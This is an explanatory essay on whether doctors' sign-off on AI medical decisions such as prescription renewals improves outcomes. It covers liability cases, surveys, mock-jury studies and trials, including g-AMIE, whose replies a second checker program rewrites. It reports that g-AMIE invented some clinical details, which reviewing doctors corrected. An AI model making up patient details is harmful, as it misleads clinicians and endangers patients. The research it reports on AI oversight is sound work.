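In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the sign-off affected who could be held responsible. A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". Physicians followed the result, and the patient died weeks later. According to Mello and Guha, the court let the case against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence gave physicians the final decision. The lawyer Black,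 in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, presents such contracts as a useful defence for companies.

So a developer has a reason to want a doctor's signature even if the doctor rarely catches anything. The signature can also help an injured patient get compensation. Lawton and colleagues, writing about England, explain that a claim against the clinician needs less evidence than a product claim, and that the employer is responsible for its staff, so someone is able to pay. The patient can win without proving how the model failed. But if patients sue the clinician because it is easier, the lawsuit may put little pressure on the company that could correct the fault for every later patient.

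Contracts can also provide compensation, without relying on a named clinician. Mello and Guha recommend contracts under which developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals have the bargaining power to get these terms because many developers are competing for their business. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault When AI Fails in Health Care* adds that hospitals can negotiate around disclaimers that shift liability to users. A patient signing up on a website can't negotiate this way, and Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system.

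A company can also accept the risk voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an autonomous eye-screening system, carries malpractice insurance for it and assumes liability for injuries it causes. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability by law from the person who supervises an AI system to the people who build it. The European Union has partly done this with a new product liability directive, which expressly counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

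### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who oversee automated systems can take the blame for failures over which they had limited control, and that this protects the technology's reputation at their expense. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling-water level, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored a filter that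 had been clogging for weeks.

A doctor who approves AI prescriptions could end up in much the same position. Suppose the software leaves a patient's fainting out of its summary, and the clinic expects the doctor to clear 60 summaries before lunch. The company chose what to display and the clinic chose the pace, but the doctor's name is on the prescription. Lawton and colleagues call such a clinician a "liability sink". They point out that a doctor may not even know that a system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and so has no particular reason to distrust it when treating a patient from one of those groups.

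Elish acknowledges that blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. The Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The lawsuits and press coverage blamed the manufacturer. The technician had no way to see the fault. A doctor who signs a prescription is easier to blame because they could usually have opened the patient's file, even if the clinic left no time to do so.

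Elish writes more about public blame than legal liability, and she accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. Her argument is therefore compatible with the best reply to it, which is that a person who will answer for a mistake has a reason to look for one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) helps explain this with a mathematical model of checking. A sensible reviewer keeps searching until the errors they are likely to find no longer justify the extra time. A missed error often harms someone else, in this case the patient, so a reviewer who considers only their own time would stop too soon. The threat of a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing makes them consider some of the patient's loss as well.

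Some evidence for this comes from aviation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that, in simulated flights, students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer automation-related errors. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that when experimenters imposed accountability on professional pilots, performance did not change significantly. A difference appeared afterwards, when pilots who said they felt accountable were compared with those who didn't. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case adding a legal penalty might achieve little.

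Accountability can also make reviewers too cautious. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to switch the AI off rather than accept the risk. Others might reject sound recommendations or order extra tests to protect themselves. Liability is most likely to improve checking when the reviewer has enough information to find an error, time to look for it and authority to stop the order. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that the law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement lets the person do, because many failures are outside that person's control.

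### Fees and professional interests

Institutions can also bill for a clinician's work. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for physicians' services, which the Social Security Act defines as professional services "performed by physicians". Separate provisions cover nurse practitioners and some other clinicians. A clinic can therefore bill for a visit at which a doctor decides to continue a drug, but it generally can't bill for a chatbot that reaches the same decision. Medicare's fee formula also includes an amount for malpractice insurance, so part of the fee pays for having a clinician who can be held legally liable.

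A payment rule can reward a careless signature as much as a careful one, which weakens this reason for requiring sign-off. Such a rule is also fairly easy to change. Medicare already has a payment code for eye screening in which software analyses the image and reports the result without a doctor. And if an insurer pays a clinic a fixed sum per patient, the clinic earns nothing extra for sign-off and has an incentive to spend less time on it.

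The medical profession has its own interest in requiring sign-off, because software that renews prescriptions takes work away from the people who now do it. Crootof and colleagues call this job-preserving purpose the "warm body" role. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that the Utah Academy of Family Physicians objected to the state's pilot, arguing that appropriate care still required human involvement. The academy's members stand to lose work, but that doesn't make their safety argument wrong. Doctronic has the opposite interest. N. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, told the magazine that AI renewals were not necessarily risky, but he also asked whether a company that sells to insurers would put the patient's welfare or lower drug spending first.

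Protecting doctors' work could benefit patients if it helped doctors keep their skills. Doctors who stop making routine decisions may get worse at difficult ones, and a clinic needs someone who can take over when the software fails. But clicking through AI summaries is poor practice for making difficult decisions or taking over from the software. Having doctors handle some cases from start to finish without the AI would be a better way to maintain those skills.

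### When sign-off reduces harm

These arguments pull in different directions, and a simple model helps to compare them. Sign-off reduces harm overall when

**e·s·H > (1 − e)·f·h + c**

- e is the AI's error rate.
- s is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- H is the average harm of an uncaught error.
- f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.
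- h is the average harm of such a change.
- c is the average cost of reviewing a case, including delay.

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the harm and cost that it adds, which are easier to forget. All the terms must be in the same unit, so someone has to decide how many days of delay are as bad as one hospital admission. Mello and Guha's framework for judging liability risk includes close counterparts to e, s and H: the likelihood of an error, the likelihood that someone detects it in time, and the harm if nobody does.

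In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the AI makes 20 errors (e = 2%). The reviewer catches eight of them (s = 40%) and misses 12. The reviewer also wrongly changes about 29 of the 980 correct outputs (f = 3%). This leaves about 41 wrong outcomes, compared with 20 without a reviewer.

Sign-off may still be worth having, because the two kinds of mistake can differ greatly in severity. Even if review were free, H would have to be more than about 3.7 times h (29.4 divided by 8) for the reviewer to do more good than harm. The table gives three invented scenarios, each with a review cost of 0.1 units per case, or 100 units for the whole batch.

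| What the mistakes do | H | h | Harm prevented | Harm and cost added | Does sign-off help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed error is serious, a wrong change is a nuisance | 100 | 1 | 800 | 129 | Yes |
| Both are minor | 5 | 1 | 40 | 129 | No |
| A missed error is serious, and a wrong change deprives the patient of a drug she needs | 100 | 30 | 800 | 982 | No |

For lisinopril, a missed pregnancy would make H very large. A wrongly refused renewal may do little harm if the patient can call the clinic and get her tablets the same day, but it may do much more if she goes without them for a month. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive that patients' inability to renew prescriptions was thought to cause about 30% of the more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical expenses from patients not taking their medicines. That is a company's estimate, but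 delay clearly belongs in the calculation.

A clinic can vary the sign-off requirement by patient. It could keep it for people with kidney disease, for whom H is high, and drop it for a healthy 35-year-old on the same tablets.

The case for review also weakens as the AI improves. If e falls to 0.2% and nothing else changes, the reviewer catches fewer than one error per 1,000 cases and still wrongly changes about 30 correct outputs. H would then have to be about 37 times h. In practice s would probably fall too, because people look less hard for something they rarely find. In Lijo's model, with his illustrative costs, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate drops below about 0.85%. Above that point, a reviewer who knows the error rate lets through errors in about 0.85% of cases, whatever that rate is, so the reviewer catches about 92% of errors when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases,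 58% at 2%, and only 15% at 1%.

What the reviewer sees matters at least as much as how carefully they look. Suppose our patient tells the chatbot that everything went grey when she stood up in church, but the software's summary reads "no dizziness or fainting". A doctor who reads only the summary can't catch this error, because the summary contains the same mistake as the recommendation. Suppose ten of the 20 errors leave some trace in the summary, such as a dose that doesn't match the label. A reviewer who spots 80% of the visible errors catches eight, which gives the 40% used above. Even perfect attention would raise s only to 50%. If 16 errors were visible in the full conversation, a reviewer who also read it would catch about 13 at the same 80% rate, but the extra reading would raise c too. Putting a short extract of the patient's own words beside each claim in the summary might achieve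 much of the gain in less time.

The model also assumes that people can agree on what an error is. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 AI decisions, all of which the researchers had already flagged as errors. The clinicians' agreement scored 0.28 on whether each decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such scores can be low when nearly all the cases belong in one category, as these were supposed to, so they may exaggerate the disagreement. But if clinicians do differ this much, they will also disagree about whether a reviewer's change corrected an error or wrongly altered the output.

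Finally, nobody knows the error rate e until someone has checked many cases, which is a reason to start with sign-off even if the plan is to drop it later. Lijo calculates that, if the checker finds every error, it would take 352 checked cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below his 0.85% threshold. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, a perfect checker would need about 300 cases with no errors found, and a reviewer who catches only 40% of errors would need about 750.

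## Whom patients trust and whom jurors blame: surveys and mock-jury studies

A clinic may have a doctor sign off on AI decisions because patients want one involved, and a doctor deciding whether to overrule the software may wonder how a jury would later judge that choice. Researchers have asked physicians, patients and mock jurors about these preferences and judgments.

### What physicians say

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 US physicians who responded between January 15 and February 2. ("Augmented intelligence" is the association's preferred term for AI.) The survey asked which of 17 uses physicians "currently incorporate into your practice". Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one, up from 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026),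 gives 81%, which includes another 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offered. The rise from 38% to 72% may also be slightly exaggerated, because the list of uses had grown and the 2026 survey also counted people who didn't finish it.

Most of this AI use is for paperwork and reading. Some 39% of physicians used AI to summarize research and standards of care, 30% used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Many of the 72% may therefore never have had to decide whether to approve an AI's clinical recommendation.

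The survey also found that 88% were at least mildly concerned about loss of skill. On a five-point scale of concern, 70% gave one of the top two ratings for medical students and residents, but only 28% did so for their own skills. These answers don't show whether doctors' skills actually decline.

The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust in AI and the likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came top, with 31% ranking them first. In the association's previous survey, *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025), 47% ranked oversight of AI devices by bodies such as the FDA first, but that list had no liability option, so the two results don't show that physicians changed their minds. In the earlier survey, 82% also said it was important that they not be held liable for an AI model's errors, and 79%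 that a physician oversee the tool's implementation. Overseeing implementation is different from approving each output, and neither report gives results for a question about case-by-case sign-off.

A survey of 2,708 physicians in China asked about decisions more like the lisinopril renewal. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* reports that 78% were receptive to AI that prescribes drugs, and 55% thought it should start with decisions about whether to continue a patient's current prescription. The paper also reports that 66% preferred designs ranging from conditional autonomy, in which the AI acts alone only in some circumstances, to full autonomy. Most were therefore willing to go further than China's 2022 rules allow, though American physicians may not agree.

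### What patients say

Pollsters seldom ask the public about AI prescribing, so the nearest evidence concerns diagnosis and treatment plans. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 adult US citizens in January whether "publicly available AI tools" should be allowed to "provide definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans". Of those surveyed, 62% said no and 18% said yes. Fewer, 54%, opposed letting these tools give medical information without a definitive diagnosis or plan. The question didn't offer a version in which a clinician checks the result, so it is unclear how many of the 62% would accept AI diagnoses or treatment plans with clinician sign-off.

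Another American web survey did offer that choice. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 524 adults said which arrangement they would trust most in a complex case:

| Arrangement | Share who trusted it most |
|---|---|
| The physician diagnoses alone | 62.8% |
| The physician diagnoses first, then consults AI | 26.7% |
| AI diagnoses first and a physician checks | 7.8% |

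The last row is the closest to sign-off and by far the least popular. Most of these people wanted a doctor to do the thinking rather than just sign a machine's conclusion. They might be less demanding about a routine renewal.

Patients elsewhere seem more favorable toward AI. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 62.0% of 12,652 patients were positive about facilities that use AI to assist diagnosis. In nine studies covered by a review, *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, that compared a physician using AI with a physician or AI alone, most patients preferred the combination. The difference is probably due in part to wording, because these questions presented AI as help for a doctor, while YouGov asked about public tools that give the answer themselves.

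Most Americans also want to know when their doctor uses AI. In a Pew poll of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 72% called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them, and 81% wanted to be told about AI that makes diagnoses (Becker's Physician Leadership, *Patients want a say over AI in their care*). In the same poll, 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care (Pew Research Center, 2026).

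Doctors who tell patients they use AI may lose some of their trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician. Those who read that the physician used AI gave lower scores for competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when it did only administrative work, and 3.15 when it helped with treatment. Clinics therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, even though most patients want to know about it. California makes it easier not to disclose by exempting reviewed messages from its labelling requirement.

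### What patients would give up for a clinician

People can tell a pollster they want a doctor involved without giving anything up. In a choice experiment, they have to give up one good thing to get another, because they pick between packages that differ in several ways at once. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine going to a clinic where an AI would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits varied at random in how accurate the AI was, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the AI and what data its developers had trained it on.

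| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, which is true if the alternative is an AI worse than a general practitioner, something few clinics would want to offer. If the AI already matches a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), while including a clinician adds 18.4. On these averages, people would give up considerable accuracy to have a clinician there. This assumes that the effects simply add up, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

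The clinician in this experiment was also present at the visit. Patients may put less value on a doctor who approves a file from another building, as in the first stage of Utah's renewal pilot, or they may not notice the difference. Every visit cost the same, so the experiment can't show what people would pay for the clinician.

Other researchers did include a price or a delay. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of this kind. Ten of them valued some feature of the AI in money or time, and three of those ten valued a human role directly.

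| Who chose | Care | Value of the human role | Another feature, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 533 members of the Australian public | Radiation therapy | US$79 for AI that assists instead of acting alone | US$2 for a consent rule on data use |
| 82 Australian professionals | Radiation oncology | 32 minutes for AI that assists instead of acting alone | 111 minutes to avoid a loss of accuracy |
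| 203 Chinese tuberculosis patients | Managing the disease | US$3.25 for a physician plus AI instead of AI alone | US$0.28 for monthly instead of weekly service |

The amounts aren't comparable across countries or treatments, but the ranking within each study is informative. The Australian public would pay more for oversight than for any other feature, while the professionals, whose preferences were measured in time, valued it least. Perhaps the professionals trust the technology more or know how little a hurried check adds. Someone renewing blood-pressure tablets would probably pay less for oversight than someone facing radiation, and even a few dollars per renewal might matter to patients who already skip doses because of cost.

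All of these choices were hypothetical, and Zhang and colleagues note that none of the studies compared them with what people do in practice. Other polls suggest that the gap between stated choices and behavior could be large. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) reports that 32% of 1,343 US adults had turned to AI for health information or advice, which is hard to reconcile with the majority who told YouGov that public AI tools shouldn't provide medical information. In the KFF poll, 77% of the public worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as did a similar majority of people who use them for health, yet 41% of those users had uploaded their own medical information.

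Attitudes and use can move in opposite directions. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024 (SSRS, 2026). Becker's Physician Leadership's *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* adds that about 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, although that figure may cover only people who use AI. People who would rather see a doctor may still use a chatbot when no doctor is available.

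Many respondents were also judging something they had never knowingly tried. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether any provider had ever used AI in their care, "to the best of your knowledge", only 607 people, about 17% of the sample, said yes. Using an AI renewal service could make patients more comfortable with it, or less comfortable if something goes wrong.

### Whom mock jurors blame

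People who want a doctor involved also expect the doctor to take responsibility. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents said the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. Mock-jury experiments test how people apply that view when something goes wrong.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the main experiment, in which more than 1,300 laypeople read about two lawsuits involving radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after treatment was delayed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI, and the other four varied what participants learned about the AI.

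AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that they were less likely to do so if the AI had missed it too. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both cases.

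But a radiologist gained little protection when the AI had also missed the problem, according to the podcast Code & Cure, which discussed the same experiment. The AI mainly added risk for the doctor who disagreed with it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced that risk, presumably because ignoring a warning is easier to excuse when the system raises many false alarms.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same research group tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected participants' judgments. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of participants found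 that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient's outcome was the same in both cases, but the second reading may have persuaded participants that the radiologist had been careful. The researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons.

### When a doctor disagrees with the software

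These results give doctors a reason to go along with a recommendation that they think is wrong. Suppose a doctor who wrongly overrules the AI has a 75% chance of losing in front of a jury, as in the single-reading case, and one who wrongly agrees with it has a 50% chance. The second figure is invented. If p is the probability that the doctor is right and the AI is wrong, overruling is legally safer only when

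**(1 − p) × 75% < p × 50%**

which means that p must be above 60%. If the two mistakes would harm the patient equally, the patient is better off with the doctor's judgment as soon as p passes 50%. A doctor who is 55% sure would therefore protect the patient by overruling the AI and protect themselves by accepting its advice. With a second reading, the 75% falls to 53% and the threshold drops to about 51%, so the conflict almost disappears.

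The practical advice for a doctor is to review the case again before overruling the software, and to record having done so. A clinic can help by tracking how often the software is wrong, since participants took error rates into account. Both precautions take time, which a doctor clearing 60 renewals in a morning may not have. Doctors shouldn't rely heavily on the exact percentages, because participants read a short written case, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate.

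It is also unclear how far the findings apply to prescribing. In the radiology cases, the AI raised an alarm and the doctor dismissed it. In a disagreement over a renewal, the software would usually recommend the tablets and the doctor would want to stop them, perhaps because the patient had fainted. Jurors may be more forgiving of a doctor who overruled the software out of caution, even if stopping the medicine led to a stroke. They may also be harsher on a doctor who approved a harmful renewal than on a radiologist who missed the same thing as the AI, because the doctor authorized the drug.

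## Does a clinician's review improve the result? Controlled experiments

Hospitals and regulators expect a doctor's review to improve an AI's decisions. Researchers can test this by comparing the decisions before and after the review, or by comparing doctors who use AI with the AI working alone. They can also put errors into the AI's output and count how many the doctor corrects.

### g-AMIE: an AI interview that a doctor approves

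Google's research system AMIE interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called g-AMIE, which takes the history and prepares the case, but a doctor must approve any advice. Actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. Each actor went through a scenario three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. A primary care physician then reviewed each case without knowing who had done the interview.

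The "g" stands for "guardrailed". During the interview, g-AMIE may not tell patients what they probably have, or recommend a test, medicine or lifestyle change for them. An instruction alone might fail when a worried patient presses for an answer, so a second AI program checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, trying up to three times. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE said it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

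The software first takes a general history. It then drafts a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions to help tell them apart, and shows the patient a summary to correct. Afterwards it drafts a message to the patient and writes a SOAP note, a standard format that separates what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and examination findings (objective), the likely diagnosis (assessment) and the next steps (plan).

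The reviewing doctor works from a screen called the "clinician cockpit", which Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the full chat, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. A careful reviewer can find mistakes in the summary by checking it against the chat. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

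One comparison group had 20 primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years in practice. The other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who were somewhat more experienced. Both groups followed the same rule against individual advice and wrote their own notes and messages. The 20 reviewing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and were told to work as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 physicians graded the results.

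| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

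g-AMIE did as well as or better than the human groups on most measures, and the actors preferred talking to it. But the last row is the one that tests sign-off. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made it worse in 13. They improved ten of the cases that nurse practitioners and physician assistants had prepared, and 12 of those from physicians. Some of this gap could arise by chance, because a weak draft has more room to improve and a strong one has more to lose. The graders also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases.

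Reviewers do more than diagnose, though. The doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up. They often added tests or recommended a higher level of care. Graders may disagree about the value of such changes, so the scores could understate what the review achieved.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study, though the saving is only approximate because the figures come from separate studies. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than human-written ones, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. They also found the review work tiring.

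Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the study as a contest between AI and clinicians. The clinicians had no training in interviewing patients by text without giving advice, an unusual task for a physician. The cases were invented, with known answers, and nobody could examine the patient. Reviewers had no training either, and they couldn't ask the patient a question before deciding. Only one grader judged whether each interview contained individual advice. Three people who labelled earlier AMIE chats for the same thing agreed 80% of the time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

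The unfamiliar interview format seriously weakens the comparison between g-AMIE and the human groups. It has less effect on the comparison of g-AMIE's notes before and after review, because both versions came from the same interview. In that comparison, experienced doctors who could see the whole conversation did not reliably improve the AI's diagnosis.

### Doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI

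In most other trials, the doctor works on the case and consults a chatbot, rather than approving a case the AI has prepared. These trials are still relevant to sign-off because some also score the AI alone. If doctors using the AI do worse than the AI alone, their contribution has lowered the score.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this question with the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the others had only the references. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

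Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 added about 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain, so it may have helped modestly or hurt slightly. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

Nobody knows why the doctors didn't benefit more from the AI. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or rejected correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The AI also had help from the researchers, who had refined its prompt, and from clinicians, who had already organized each patient's story into a summary. A chatbot that had to get the same facts from a confused patient might have done much worse.

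The same group found a different pattern when it tested decisions about what to do next rather than diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians worked through up to five cases, deciding, for example, how to follow up a lung nodule found by chance. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The scores are low because the marking scheme gave points for every reasonable answer, more than anyone would write down. GPT-4 helped the physicians, but the trial couldn't show that the physicians added anything to GPT-4. With only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone, it couldn't rule out a difference of several points either way.

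The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that the extra time could be useful thinking or just the work of checking the AI. The marking scheme is a bigger problem for assessing sign-off, because it gave credit for right answers but deducted nothing for wrong ones. A doctor who deleted a dangerous suggestion from GPT-4 therefore earned no points for it.

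GPT-4 is now an old model. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions that physicians had sent to specialists at an academic hospital. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, and the scoring gave more weight to serious mistakes. This scoring comes closer to what a patient cares about than a count of correct answers does.

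Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States, and each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians' conversations with the chatbot averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and they often left out good recommendations it had given them. Wu and colleagues estimate that if the physicians had added these recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the AI's.

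That last result is encouraging for human review because it means the doctors knew things the AI had missed. In this trial, they started from a blank page and had to add anything they wanted from the chatbot. Under sign-off, the AI's recommendations are already in the draft and the doctor has to remove the bad ones. Doctors would then leave out fewer good recommendations, but they might also accept more bad ones.

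A reviewer also has to notice what the draft leaves out, such as a recommendation for an urgent blood test, when nothing on the screen looks wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 20 general AI models and four medical products on the same kind of case, and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

Better collaboration between clinicians and AI might help. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial of a version of GPT-4 set up to work through a case with the clinician. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. But the trial didn't show that the clinician and AI together were better than the AI alone.

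In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians gave an answer, saw the answer and sources from an AI called CORA, then decided whether to change their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model from Meta. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

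The counts in the paper imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions.

| Physician's final answer | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |

The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors, or 34%. But they also finished with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right, usually because they had kept their own wrong answer. They made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 if they had accepted all of CORA's answers. If the physicians had been much better than CORA, the same amount of disagreement could have improved the result.

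Doctors usually do better with AI than without it, but the trials that also score the AI alone have not shown that adding a doctor improves on its score. This pattern has held from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4, although the trials don't all measure the same thing.

### Catching errors that researchers have planted

When an AI is right most of the time, a reviewer has few mistakes to catch. Researchers can plant errors to create more, and they then know in advance what the reviewer should find.

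In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how physicians review replies to patient messages, a task close to ordinary sign-off. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, either false statements or omissions that could harm the patient.

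Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. The catch rate was therefore 25% to 35%, a little below the 40% in the earlier invented example weighing the benefits of sign-off. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts made the work easier.

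Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since 65% to 75% of physicians missed each error, some must have edited the draft and still left the error in, perhaps softening the tone or adding a greeting. A clinic that counts edits as evidence of careful review would wrongly credit those physicians with catching the error.

The sample was small, and the results depend a lot on which four errors the researchers chose. The study also had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch. Some physicians might have made the same mistakes without AI, particularly the omissions.

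Experiments with images have found a similar weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which some of the supposed AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious disease consultation, describes the AI program as "purported", so the radiologists were responding to the AI label as much as to any real software.

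Clinicians can perform worse with wrong advice than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were far less accurate at diagnosis when given incorrect AI recommendations than when working without AI. *Black Box Warning* gives an older example, in which false alerts from decision-support software for electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. Average scores can hide this kind of harm, because the benefit of the AI's correct advice can outweigh it.

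*Black Box Warning* also cites a study in which clinicians did better. When automated electrocardiogram readings falsely diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians rejected the diagnosis in about three-quarters of cases. The errors they missed led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10% of all cases.

| Study | What the clinician had to catch | Share caught |
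|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Planted errors in drafts of patient messages | 25–35% |
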